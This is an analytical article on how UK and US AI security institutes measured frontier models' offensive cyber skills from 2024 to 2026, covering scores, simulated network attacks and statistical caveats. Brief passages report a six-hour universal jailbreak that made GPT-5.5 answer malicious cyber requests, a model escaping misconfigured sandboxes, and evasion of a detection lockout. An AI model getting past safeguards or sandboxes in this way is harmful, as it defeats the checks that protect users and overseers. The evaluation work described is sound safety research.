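The averages published in December also do not quite match the individual task results. o1-preview's average stayed at 25.8%, although its success rate rose to 100% on two tasks and did not fall enough on others to cancel that out. Its individual task rates average about 27%. o1's task rates average 35.5%, one point above the published 34.5%. US AISI did not explain these differences, which are small compared with o1's lead but not compared with the changes between the two months.

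The British scores also changed. On apprentice-level tasks, the October Sonnet went from solving five of 14 (36%) to six of 13 (46%). UK AISI did not say why this level had one fewer task when the whole suite still had 47, but it may have given the task a different rating. Removing a failed task would have raised Sonnet's score only to 38%, so the model must also have solved at least one more. The June Sonnet solved three tasks that it had failed in November. It solved one of those in only one of ten attempts, so luck alone could explain that change.

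These shifts are large enough to change how much progress o1 appears to make over Sonnet. In the December report, o1 led the October Sonnet by 4.7 points on Cybench's Pass@1. Using Sonnet's score from the November report instead would wrongly put the lead at 8 points. On the British apprentice tasks, o1 scored 36%, slightly below the October Sonnet's score in the December report but equal to its score in the November report.

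## The UK Frontier AI Trends Report: change from 2023 to 2025

The joint reports of late 2024 each compared one new model with a few named ones. A year later, UK AISI published a broader summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems without naming them. Its main cyber finding is that the best models completed 50% of apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. UK AISI also reported the first time a model completed an expert-level task.

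The report came out on December 18, 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as UK AISI's first public overview of how the most advanced AI systems are changing. Before then, the institute had published one set of cyber results on its own, in May 2024.

### Five models named after colours

The May 2024 results came from tests that UK AISI ran in April on models the public could already use, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. UK AISI called the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

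Each model attempted 105 capture-the-flag tasks. Eighty-three came from picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University competition for high school students, and 12 came from CSAW, a university-level competition that UK AISI used again later that year. Experts wrote the other ten privately. The models worked in a scaffold with a Python interpreter, a command line and file editing. For the harder tasks, UK AISI added the specialist software that human contestants use. A model had three attempts at each task and got credit if any succeeded.

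The most capable models solved more than half of the high school tasks. On the university tasks, they could sometimes work out what a compiled file did, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Cryptography was the hardest area. Scores on the private tasks were similar, which UK AISI took as a sign that the models had not simply seen the solutions during training. But there were only ten private tasks, each worth ten percentage points, so the check could have detected only a large effect. UK AISI also cautioned that the public tasks were designed for teaching and might not cover the skills that matter most in real attacks.

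Because the models are anonymous, these results can't show what changed from one version to the next. If Blue did better than Green, the two could be successive models from one company or competing models from different companies. Readers also can't find Purple's successor in a later report and compare their scores. UK AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, so the companies could follow their own progress in a way the public couldn't.

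The May results also can't be compared directly with those in the Trends Report. UK AISI sorted the May tasks by the level of student they were written for, while the Trends Report's scale uses years of professional experience. UK AISI also counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded once in three attempts, so an agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would get credit about 27% of the time. The May results are still broadly consistent with the later report in showing that the best public models in early 2024 could solve simple hacking exercises and not much more.

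### The rise at apprentice level

The Trends Report's cyber chart has four lines, one for each difficulty level from technical non-expert to expert. The table lists the points on the chart that UK AISI dated and described in words.

| Models released in | Difficulty level | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2022 | Technical non-expert | Average first above 20% |
| Late 2023 | Apprentice | Average below 9% |
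| Early 2024 | Apprentice | Average just over 10% |
| Last quarter of 2024 | Apprentice | Average first above 20% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Expert | First task completed |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Apprentice | Average of 50% |

Most of the gain at apprentice level came from late 2024 onward. The line did not pass 20% until the last quarter of 2024, so it rose by at most about ten points between early 2024 and that autumn, then by at least 30 points in the following year.

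The percentages are average success rates over ten attempts per task, which is the Pass@1 measure. They will usually be lower than the Pass@10 scores in the British parts of the 2024 joint reports. In November 2024 the October Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice tasks at least once in ten attempts, while the chart's note for the same quarter gives an average "above 20%". Both numbers could describe the same model. Comparing the 36% with the 50% from 2025 would understate progress, because the two figures count success differently.

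The chart plots each model at the date its company first released it, not the date UK AISI tested it. UK AISI began testing in November 2023, so it must have tested the models from 2022 at least several months after their release. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later checkpoint (a saved version from a different point in training) but plotted the score at the original release date. For example, if UK AISI had tested the October Sonnet and plotted it in June, the June score would include any gains from the upgrade. UK AISI noted that this practice may make progress look slower than it was, since it raises the early part of the line.

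### How much data is behind the chart?

UK AISI did not say how many models or tasks the cyber chart is based on, and it described the tasks only as a representative subset of its full suite. The figure of more than 30 systems covers all of its research, including biology, chemistry and safeguards, and some of those systems may not have attempted the cyber tasks. The chart marks which models are reasoning models but does not name any model or company. UK AISI said it wanted to show broad trends, not compare particular models or developers.

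Outsiders don't have a task count, but they can still estimate whether the rise from 10% to 50% could be an accident of a small test. If the apprentice level still had 14 tasks, as it did in November 2024, the standard error of a 50% average would be at most about 14 points, and the rise would be about two and a half times its own standard error. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the models presumably attempted many of the same tasks and UK AISI has probably added more tasks. The rise is therefore very likely real, though its exact size is uncertain.

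A bigger gap is that the Trends Report doesn't say whether the tasks stayed the same. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes building "progressively harder evaluations" since 2023. In November 2024 only four of UK AISI's 47 tasks were above apprentice level, so it had probably written or collected harder ones by the time it drew a line for expert tasks. If it also added apprentice tasks, a fair comparison would require running the old models on them, and the Trends Report doesn't say whether UK AISI did this.

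### A line that can only rise

Each line on the chart shows the best score so far. When a new model beats every earlier one, the line steps up to the new score. When it doesn't, the line stays flat. Here is an invented example with five models, in order of release:

| Model | Its own score | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% |
| B | 18% | 18% |
| C | 14% | 18% |
| D | 30% | 30% |
| E | 26% | 30% |

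The line goes from 10% to 18% to 30% and never falls. It would look the same if nobody had released C or E. If B and C came from the same company, C's users got a model that was worse at these tasks than the one it replaced, but the line doesn't show that.

In December 2024, o1 scored below the older October Sonnet on the British non-expert tasks. A line tracking the best score so far would have stayed flat and left o1 out.

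This kind of line is useful to a government that wants to know what the most capable attacker could get hold of, since an older model that scores better is usually still available. It doesn't show whether new releases typically improve on their predecessors. It is also biased slightly upward, because a lucky score stays on the chart until another model beats it. With ten attempts per task, luck probably adds a few points at most. That is small compared with a 40-point rise, but it could account for one of the smaller steps.

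### A higher score or a harder task?

UK AISI described progress both as a higher success rate at one difficulty level and as success at a harder level. The success rate is more informative while models can do only some of the tasks at a level. With a success rate of 50%, apprentice tasks could still distinguish a strong model from a weak one. The rate is also an average over many attempts, so one lucky success barely changes it.

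It loses this advantage as scores approach 100%. In November 2024, the October Sonnet solved about 26 of the 29 non-expert tasks at least once. A far better model could have solved only about three more, so a gain from 90% to 100% might reflect a small improvement or a very large one. Once models solve nearly all the tasks at one level, success on harder tasks is a better measure of improvement.

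The first success at a harder level is a weak form of that evidence, however. Suppose there are ten expert tasks and a model makes ten attempts at each. A single success in those 100 attempts would count as the first completion of an expert-level task, although the model's average would be 1%. A first success also becomes more likely with every model and task that testers add. UK AISI did not name the model from the second quarter of 2025 or give its success rate in the text. The claim shows that a model could complete at least one expert-level task, but not how often an attacker could rely on it to succeed.

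UK AISI wrote in its list of milestones that models "started completing expert-level tasks" in 2025, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023. This milestone compares occasional successes at the two levels and does not describe typical performance at either. The best models failed more than nine in ten of their attempts at apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, and they still failed half in the third quarter of 2025.

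According to the chart's title, AI models perform cyber tasks as well as technical non-experts. The report gives human experts' scores on the same questions for biology and chemistry, but it gives no human scores for the cyber tasks. The comparison therefore rests on the difficulty ratings, and UK AISI had warned in 2024 against reading them this way.

The report's cyber range shows why that warning matters. The range had nine flags, and UK AISI published results for the first three, rating the first at non-expert level and the next two at apprentice level. Models were increasingly able to get the first flag, but success rates on the other two remained low, even though the best models averaged 50% on apprentice tasks in the main suite. This could be chance, since there were only two apprentice-level flags, or tasks inside a network may be harder than their ratings suggest. The results also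 treat each flag in isolation, so they don't measure whether a model could complete the whole attack.

The apprentice percentages soon became less useful for tracking the best models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May 2026 two new models had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in the institute's narrow suite. By then, most evidence about the frontier had to come from harder tests.

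### What counts as an apprentice?

The 2024 reports defined an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The Trends Report's list of milestones describes apprentice-level tasks as requiring less than one year of experience, and a passage in its main text refers to tasks that require one year. On their own, these figures suggest that UK AISI had lowered the experience threshold for apprentice-level tasks.

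The report's glossary still defines an apprentice as having one to three years of experience, the same as in 2024, so the shorter figures are most likely loose wording in a summary. There is no sign that UK AISI moved easier tasks into the apprentice category. If it had, some of the headline rise to 50% would be due to easier tasks rather than more capable models. UK AISI may have adjusted the ratings of individual tasks. The number of apprentice tasks changed from 14 to 13 in late 2024 without explanation, which suggests this.

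The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the first expert-level task as requiring "up to 10 years" of experience, but UK AISI described it as requiring more than ten. On UK AISI's scale, three to ten years is the practitioner level, so the announcement makes the task sound one level lower than the institute rated it.

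### Better models or better scaffolds?

UK AISI tested how much a better scaffold could improve results without changing the model. Its staff spent two weeks revising the prompts, the command-line tool and the way the agent handled long tasks. Their changes included adding material from CAPEC, a public catalogue of common attack patterns. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the new scaffold raised the model's average success rate by 9.8 percentage points over the institute's previous best.

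With the new scaffold, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate as it did with a scaffold without this tuning. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore have made several times as many attempts with the same model.

UK AISI was inconsistent about which tasks it used to measure the gain. In the main text it names its development set, but in the chart's caption it names its cyber task set and describes the development tasks as separate. If UK AISI measured the gain on the tasks it had tuned the scaffold for, the 9.8 points probably overstate how much the scaffold would help on other tasks.

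Even so, a gain of that size from two weeks' work makes the long-term trend harder to interpret. UK AISI's scaffolds presumably improved between 2023 and 2025, and if it tested the early models only with early scaffolds, part of the 40-point rise came from better scaffolds. The report doesn't include a breakdown, and the 9.8 points can't be subtracted from the 40 because they come from one model on a different mix of tasks. Still, the scaffold gain is only about a quarter of the rise, so better models probably account for much of it.

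Software engineering provides the most direct comparison of the two causes. On SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, UK AISI compared the strongest models using a minimal scaffold with the strongest models using the best scaffold built by outside developers. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models with minimal scaffolds had generally failed to match the best agents of the previous generation. The gap had narrowed by 2025, but UK AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark was running out of hard problems, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

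UK AISI thought it was probably underestimating what models could do in general. It did not always build a scaffold specifically for each model, often could not train the models further, and gave them less computing time than they could have used. The trend would not be distorted if the underestimates were equally large every year. But if UK AISI got better at drawing out models' abilities over those two years, the underestimates would have shrunk, and the chart would overstate how much the models themselves improved.

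### Updates in 2026

UK AISI planned to publish regular editions of the report, but no second edition seems to have appeared in 2026. When the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on December 1, its website still directed readers to the first. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI separately updated the report's estimate of how long it took for the length of cyber tasks that models could complete to double, from about eight months to 4.7 months.

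In July 2026 UK AISI named models again when it compared open-weight and closed models on 70 of its narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Unlike the Trends Report, the comparison gave the number of tasks. It also included some results from internal tests in 2025. The new scores aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier chart, because the tasks may be different and each had five attempts instead of ten.

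## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, spring 2026

In April 2026, UK AISI published reports on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two. Both models scored around 70% on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, too close to show which was better. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better on the simulated networks than the earlier checkpoint.

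UK AISI had kept the models in the Trends Report anonymous, but it named these two. It also used Mythos Preview as a reference model for GPT-5.5, so the newest models from two rival developers can be compared directly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available when UK AISI published its report on the model on April 30.

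### Two simulated networks

UK AISI had two cyber ranges at the time. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts with network access but no usernames or passwords. It has to find out what is on the network, exploit vulnerable software, and steal login details to move between machines. The goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database.

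*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives "over 10 hours" for what appears to be the same range, which is less precise but consistent with AISI's estimate.

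The second range, Cooling Tower, has only seven steps. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The attacker has to get through ordinary office IT systems to reach the controls.

UK AISI and the security company Irregular had set the baseline for both ranges in a March 2026 paper by Folkerts and colleagues, *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*. McFadyen and colleagues report that the agent in that paper had 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt and made five to ten attempts. It ran in the usual loop with Kali Linux's security tools. When the record of an attack grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary.

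### Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones

AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, averaged 16 and never completed all 32.

The completions alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If two equally good models each made ten attempts and three of the 20 succeeded, all three successes would come from the same model about 21% of the time. The average number of steps adds evidence because it includes progress made in failed attempts.

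Most of the six-step gap between Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6's 16 comes from Mythos Preview's three completed attempts. Its ten attempts totaled about 220 steps, and the three completed ones account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. This comparison somewhat understates Mythos Preview's performance, since it leaves out that model's best attempts and keeps all of Opus 4.6's. But it suggests that Mythos Preview often got stuck too, and that its main advantage was sometimes getting past the later obstacles.

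Steps also differ in difficulty, so an average of 22 against 16 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview was 38% more capable. Each step generally depends on those before it, and one hard step can hold up an agent that could have done the next five.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is even, because both models had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens. Some other models on UK AISI's chart, which plots the average number of steps against tokens used, had different limits.

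| Models | Attempts behind the average up to 10 million tokens | Attempts behind the average up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | None |

Beyond 10 million tokens, the lines for four of the models average only five attempts each. A line could rise or fall at that point just because the average covers fewer attempts. The runs for the two oldest models ended at 10 million tokens, so comparing their final averages with Mythos Preview's 22 steps would exaggerate the progress since 2024. Models kept making progress as the token budget grew, and the older ones might have got further with ten times as many tokens.

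Mythos Preview did not finish the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the IT section, so UK AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Anthropic took a similar result as evidence that the model's improvement was limited. Both interpretations are fair, because the model failed to complete an attack but its skill with industrial controls remained largely untested.

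In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview had a success rate of 73% on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. Each model on the chart for the two harder levels had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For the two easier levels, the limit was 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and UK AISI gave older models ten attempts and newer ones five. This difference doesn't bias the scores, because they are averages of single attempts.

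### GPT-5.5 on the expert tasks

By late April the suite had 95 tasks at four difficulty levels, about twice the 47 it had in 2024. UK AISI had built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. These tasks include reverse engineering, attacking cryptography, exploiting errors in how programs handle memory, and unpacking disguised malware. All the leading models had been solving the basic tasks since at least February, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.5 averaged 99% at practitioner level.

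Only the expert tasks still showed clear differences between models. The second column of the table gives the average success rates from UK AISI's GPT-5.5 report. The third gives the equivalent number of successful attempts, assuming 21 expert tasks with five attempts each.

| Model | Expert tasks | Successes in 105 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
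| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

The figure of 21 tasks comes from earlier results on the same model. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes some of the findings. It reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% ± 12.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (Pass@5), compared with 71.4% ± 19.8% for GPT-5.4. It does not explain the plus-or-minus figures.

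The error margins match 95% confidence intervals for a set of 21 tasks. Nineteen out of 21 is 90.5%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.905 × 0.095 / 20), or 12.9 points. The same calculation for 15 out of 21 gives 71.4% ± 19.8 points. The error bars in the 2024 reports showed only one standard error. The new intervals are approximate near the top of the scale, where 90.5% plus 12.9 points exceeds 100%.

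GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differ by three successes in 105 attempts, and the uncertainty intervals are far too wide to rank one above the other. OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-5.5 averaged 66.7% ± 15.9% on single attempts, so an error of several points in either direction would be ordinary. UK AISI also treated the gap as within the margin of error.

The improvement over GPT-5.4 is better supported, though not conclusive. GPT-5.5 solved 19 of the 21 tasks at least once, while GPT-5.4 solved 15. Even if those 19 included all 15 that GPT-5.4 solved, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. GPT-5.5's average success rate was also 19 points higher, and other organizations' tests of the two models also favor GPT-5.5.

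GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and averaged about 22 steps, the same average as Mythos Preview. It did not finish Cooling Tower, where it also got stuck on the IT systems.

Before release, OpenAI gave UK AISI two versions of GPT-5.5 to test, one close to the public version and one that refused fewer hacking requests. In a separate test of the safeguards, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that made GPT-5.5 answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. This suggests that a determined customer could have got past the public version's refusals. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version.

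### Why does Mythos Preview have two expert scores?

UK AISI first reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, but later in April it compared GPT-5.5 against a Mythos Preview score of 68.6%. The Decoder and Digital Watch covered the second report without mentioning the change.

If there were 21 tasks with five attempts each both times, Claude Mythos Preview fell from 77 successes to 72. GPT-5.5 rose from 70 in the system card to 75 in UK AISI's own report, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 55.

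Both changes are just under 5 points, and chance variation between UK AISI's test runs could account for them. The interval OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 helps estimate that variation because it shows how widely scores varied from task to task. They varied less than they would have if the model had solved each task either every time or never, so it must have solved some tasks only some of the time. Repeating all 105 attempts would typically move the average by about 3 points, and two separate runs would typically differ by 4 to 5 points.

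UK AISI may also have changed the tasks, but adding or removing just one would not explain the second score. Removing a task that Mythos Preview always solved would have left its score above 71%, and adding one that it always failed would have left it above 69%. UK AISI could have replaced a task or corrected how it marked some attempts. The second score is less likely to have come from the newer checkpoint, because UK AISI still gave Mythos Preview's result on The Last Ones as three in ten.

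The safest comparison uses the two scores that UK AISI published together, 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Using Mythos Preview's score from the first report instead would reverse their order. The ranking was unstable even within April, since GPT-5.5 had the second-highest average of any model when OpenAI published its system card.

### Does a second developer make it a trend?

After testing GPT-5.5, UK AISI argued that the jump it had seen in Mythos Preview was not unique to one model, because a second company had now reached a similar level. It suggested that hacking ability was emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. According to Digital Watch, UK AISI expected that further increases could follow quickly if this was true.

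The results show that more than one company could build a model of roughly this strength. Until GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview's capability could have depended on something only Anthropic had. Anthropic had traced an unusually fast rise in its own index of general capability to specific advances by its human researchers, which it kept confidential. OpenAI must have either made similar advances or found another route, and it did so within weeks. For a government planning its defences, the fact that a second company can build such a model matters more than which model is slightly ahead.

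It is less certain that the two were equally capable. With so few tasks, a real difference of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, found a difference in its own vulnerability-detection tests. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes XBOW's chart as showing about 11 finds for every miss by Mythos Preview and about 7.5 for GPT-5.5, or roughly 92% and 88% of the vulnerabilities. But XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, called the two models comparable and pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more scaffolding.

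The claim about by-products is harder to test with these scores. A model's score could rise because it had become a better programmer in general or because its developer had trained it on hacking tasks, and the score would look the same either way. Distinguishing the two would require information about the training, or a model whose coding had improved without any security training. UK AISI's explanation is plausible, since its tasks consist largely of reading code, writing code and working through long sequences of commands. But although two companies succeeded, both may have trained their models specifically for hacking.

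Not all of the newest models reach this level. In the GPT-5.5 report, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced in the same month as Mythos Preview, scored 48.6% on the expert tasks, 20 points below Mythos Preview and slightly below GPT-5.4.

Evidence of a trend over time has to come from earlier models, because two models tested in the same month can't establish one. The best evidence is from McFadyen and colleagues, who compared ten Anthropic and OpenAI models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 of UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The rank correlation between release date and success rate was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every later model beat every earlier one. Newer models solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably and with fewer tokens. The rise therefore began well before Mythos Preview and occurred in both companies' models.

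Tests by other organizations suggest that GPT-5.5 continued this rise, but the size of the increase varied between tests. OpenAI ran its recent models through 15 of its own simulated attacks, counting each as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight, GPT-5.3-Codex 12, GPT-5.4 11 and GPT-5.5 14. In Irregular's tests on 11 long attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before release and found that it outperformed earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag tasks and in finding vulnerabilities. But when CAISI's experts worked with the model directly, they saw only a "marginal increase" in ability over GPT-5.3-Codex.

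Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the next Mythos model, Mythos 5, scored "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development. Progress may have slowed after an exceptional release. The tests may also have been too easy to show a larger gain, because Mythos Preview had already reached the top of nearly all of Anthropic's existing cyber evaluations.

### The May retest

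After its first report, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also gave to its partners. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI reported that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

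| Model and date of results | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint, April | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card, April | 1 of 10 | Not finished |
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI's report, April 30 | 2 of 10 | Not finished |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | No result given |

The doubling from three successes to six is well within what chance can produce. The two checkpoints had nine successes in 20 attempts overall. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for such small numbers.

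GPT-5.5's results show how easily these counts change. UK AISI first reported one out of ten, then two, then three, and nobody has explained the differences. UK AISI may have made new attempts each time or tested slightly different versions. In describing the May chart, The Decoder calls the line GPT-5.5-Cyber, which may be a separate version for security work, although UK AISI's own text calls the model GPT-5.5.

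The Cooling Tower result is more important because the first checkpoint never finished that range, while the newer one finished it three times. UK AISI did not say how many attempts the first checkpoint made. If it made ten, equally good models would produce a gap this large about 21% of the time. Neither range's result is convincing on its own, but both favour the newer checkpoint, and an exact test that combines them gives a p-value of about 0.07. The newer checkpoint was probably better at these attacks, but there is no good estimate of how much better.

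The IT systems in Cooling Tower had stopped the first checkpoint, so the first report left open whether a model could complete the industrial part of the attack. The newer checkpoint got through those systems and finished the attack, which showed that a model could complete the industrial part once it got there, at least in this simulation.

UK AISI gave the newer checkpoint's average number of steps completed only as a line on a chart, though an exact figure could have shown more clearly how far it had improved. Because six of its ten attempts were complete, the average must be at least 19. If the four failed attempts got about as far as the first checkpoint's failures did, the average would be around 26, compared with 22 for the first checkpoint.

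More tokens might not have raised it much. UK AISI had reported in April that the first checkpoint was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint levelled off within that limit, at a high average that was still short of all 32 steps. They count a model as levelling off only if its average barely rises when the budget doubles. With so few attempts, one extra step in any attempt would have exceeded their threshold. By that measure, the attempts still unfinished at 50 million tokens made no further progress up to 100 million.

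UK AISI took the retest as a sign that a large jump in capability does not always require a new model release. The evidence for this jump is only moderate, but the retest does show a practical problem with identifying results by model name. Anthropic's system card describes external tests of an "early snapshot" of Mythos Preview, UK AISI's April report covers the first of the two checkpoints it received, and McFadyen and colleagues used the second. All three documents use the same name, so combining their results could make a change between checkpoints look like an effect of the token budget or the agent, or the reverse.

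### Networks without defenders

Neither range had defensive tools to block an attack or a security team watching the network, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alerts. UK AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, and said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

These conditions make an attack easier. The agent does not have to find a way into the network, which in a real intrusion might involve tricking an employee into revealing a password. It can search noisily for weaknesses because nobody will notice and disconnect it. Each of the ten attempts is independent, whereas a real organization that detected a failed attack could change its passwords and repair the weakness before the next one. Three successes in ten attempts on the range therefore doesn't mean the agent would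 succeed as often against a monitored company.

The weaknesses in the ranges are nevertheless realistic. According to OpenAI, they include outdated software, badly configured systems and reused passwords, all of which are common in real networks. Many small organizations also have little monitoring, so for them the simulation may be fairly close to reality, apart from the head start it gives the attacker.

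In other tests that spring, Irregular found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts at simulated network attacks but only 54% of attempts at challenges that required evading detection. The gap gives some idea of how much defences help, but it is not a direct measure because the two sets of tests may differ in other ways. Irregular also saw weaknesses in the model's operational security (its ability to stay hidden), which could limit it in real attacks.

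One of OpenAI's own scenarios included a detection system that temporarily locked the agent out if it set off too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 got past it at least once in 16 tries, and the two previous models never did. Models were therefore already beginning to show some ability to avoid defences, at least in simple simulations.

Anthropic reported that the early snapshot of Mythos Preview was highly capable of breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, when it could use known flaws or configuration mistakes. The snapshot failed to find any new way out when the sandbox was up to date and properly configured.

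UK AISI planned to build ranges with software that detects attacks on individual machines, active monitoring, and simulated responses to attacks in progress. It wanted these defences partly for realism and partly because undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

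## The UK estimates of how fast cyber capability doubles

UK AISI also tracks progress by how long its hacking tasks take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024. When it published the newer figure in May 2026, it added that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since gone well beyond both trends.

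Task length has no maximum, unlike a percentage score, but measuring it requires long enough tasks, and UK AISI was running out of those by spring 2026.

### From success rates to a time horizon

The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that mostly studies software engineering. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. UK AISI applies the idea to its narrow cyber suite, the collection of self-contained capture-the-flag tasks, and usually reports the 80% horizon:

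1. It gives each task a human completion time. For over a third of the tasks, it timed experts doing the work. For the rest, experts estimated how long the work would take.
2. It runs each model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and records the success rates.
3. It fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to human completion time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

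The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Its basic form is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human completion time, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^k. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, describes a "penalised" version of this fit, which discourages extreme curves when the data alone can't rule them out.

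UK AISI's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. It did not publish the steepness (k) of that model's curve, so the table assumes k = 1, meaning the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles.

| Human completion time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
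| 128 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |

With this slope, the same model has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. Comparing horizons from different studies therefore requires checking their success thresholds. The 16 minutes is the time a human expert would need for a task, and Sonnet 4.5 might take more or less time. UK AISI limits the claim to tasks similar to those in its suite and to its own testing setup.

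### From horizons to a doubling time

To estimate the rate of change, UK AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time. If H₀ is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time in months, the horizon after m months is H₀ × 2^(m/D). On a chart with a logarithmic scale, this curve is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper.

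If horizons double every D months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. With a doubling time of eight months, they become about 2.8 times as long after one year and 8 times as long after two. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they become about 5.9 times as long after one year and about 34 times as long after two. UK AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model of past results and says it is neither a forecast nor a fixed law.

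### Why eight months became 4.7

UK AISI's Trends Report was the first to give the eight-month estimate. Its chart showed the 50% horizon rising from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Doubling every eight months over that period would mean roughly a tenfold rise, for example from seven minutes to 70. UK AISI called eight months an "estimated upper bound", so it already thought the true doubling time might be shorter.

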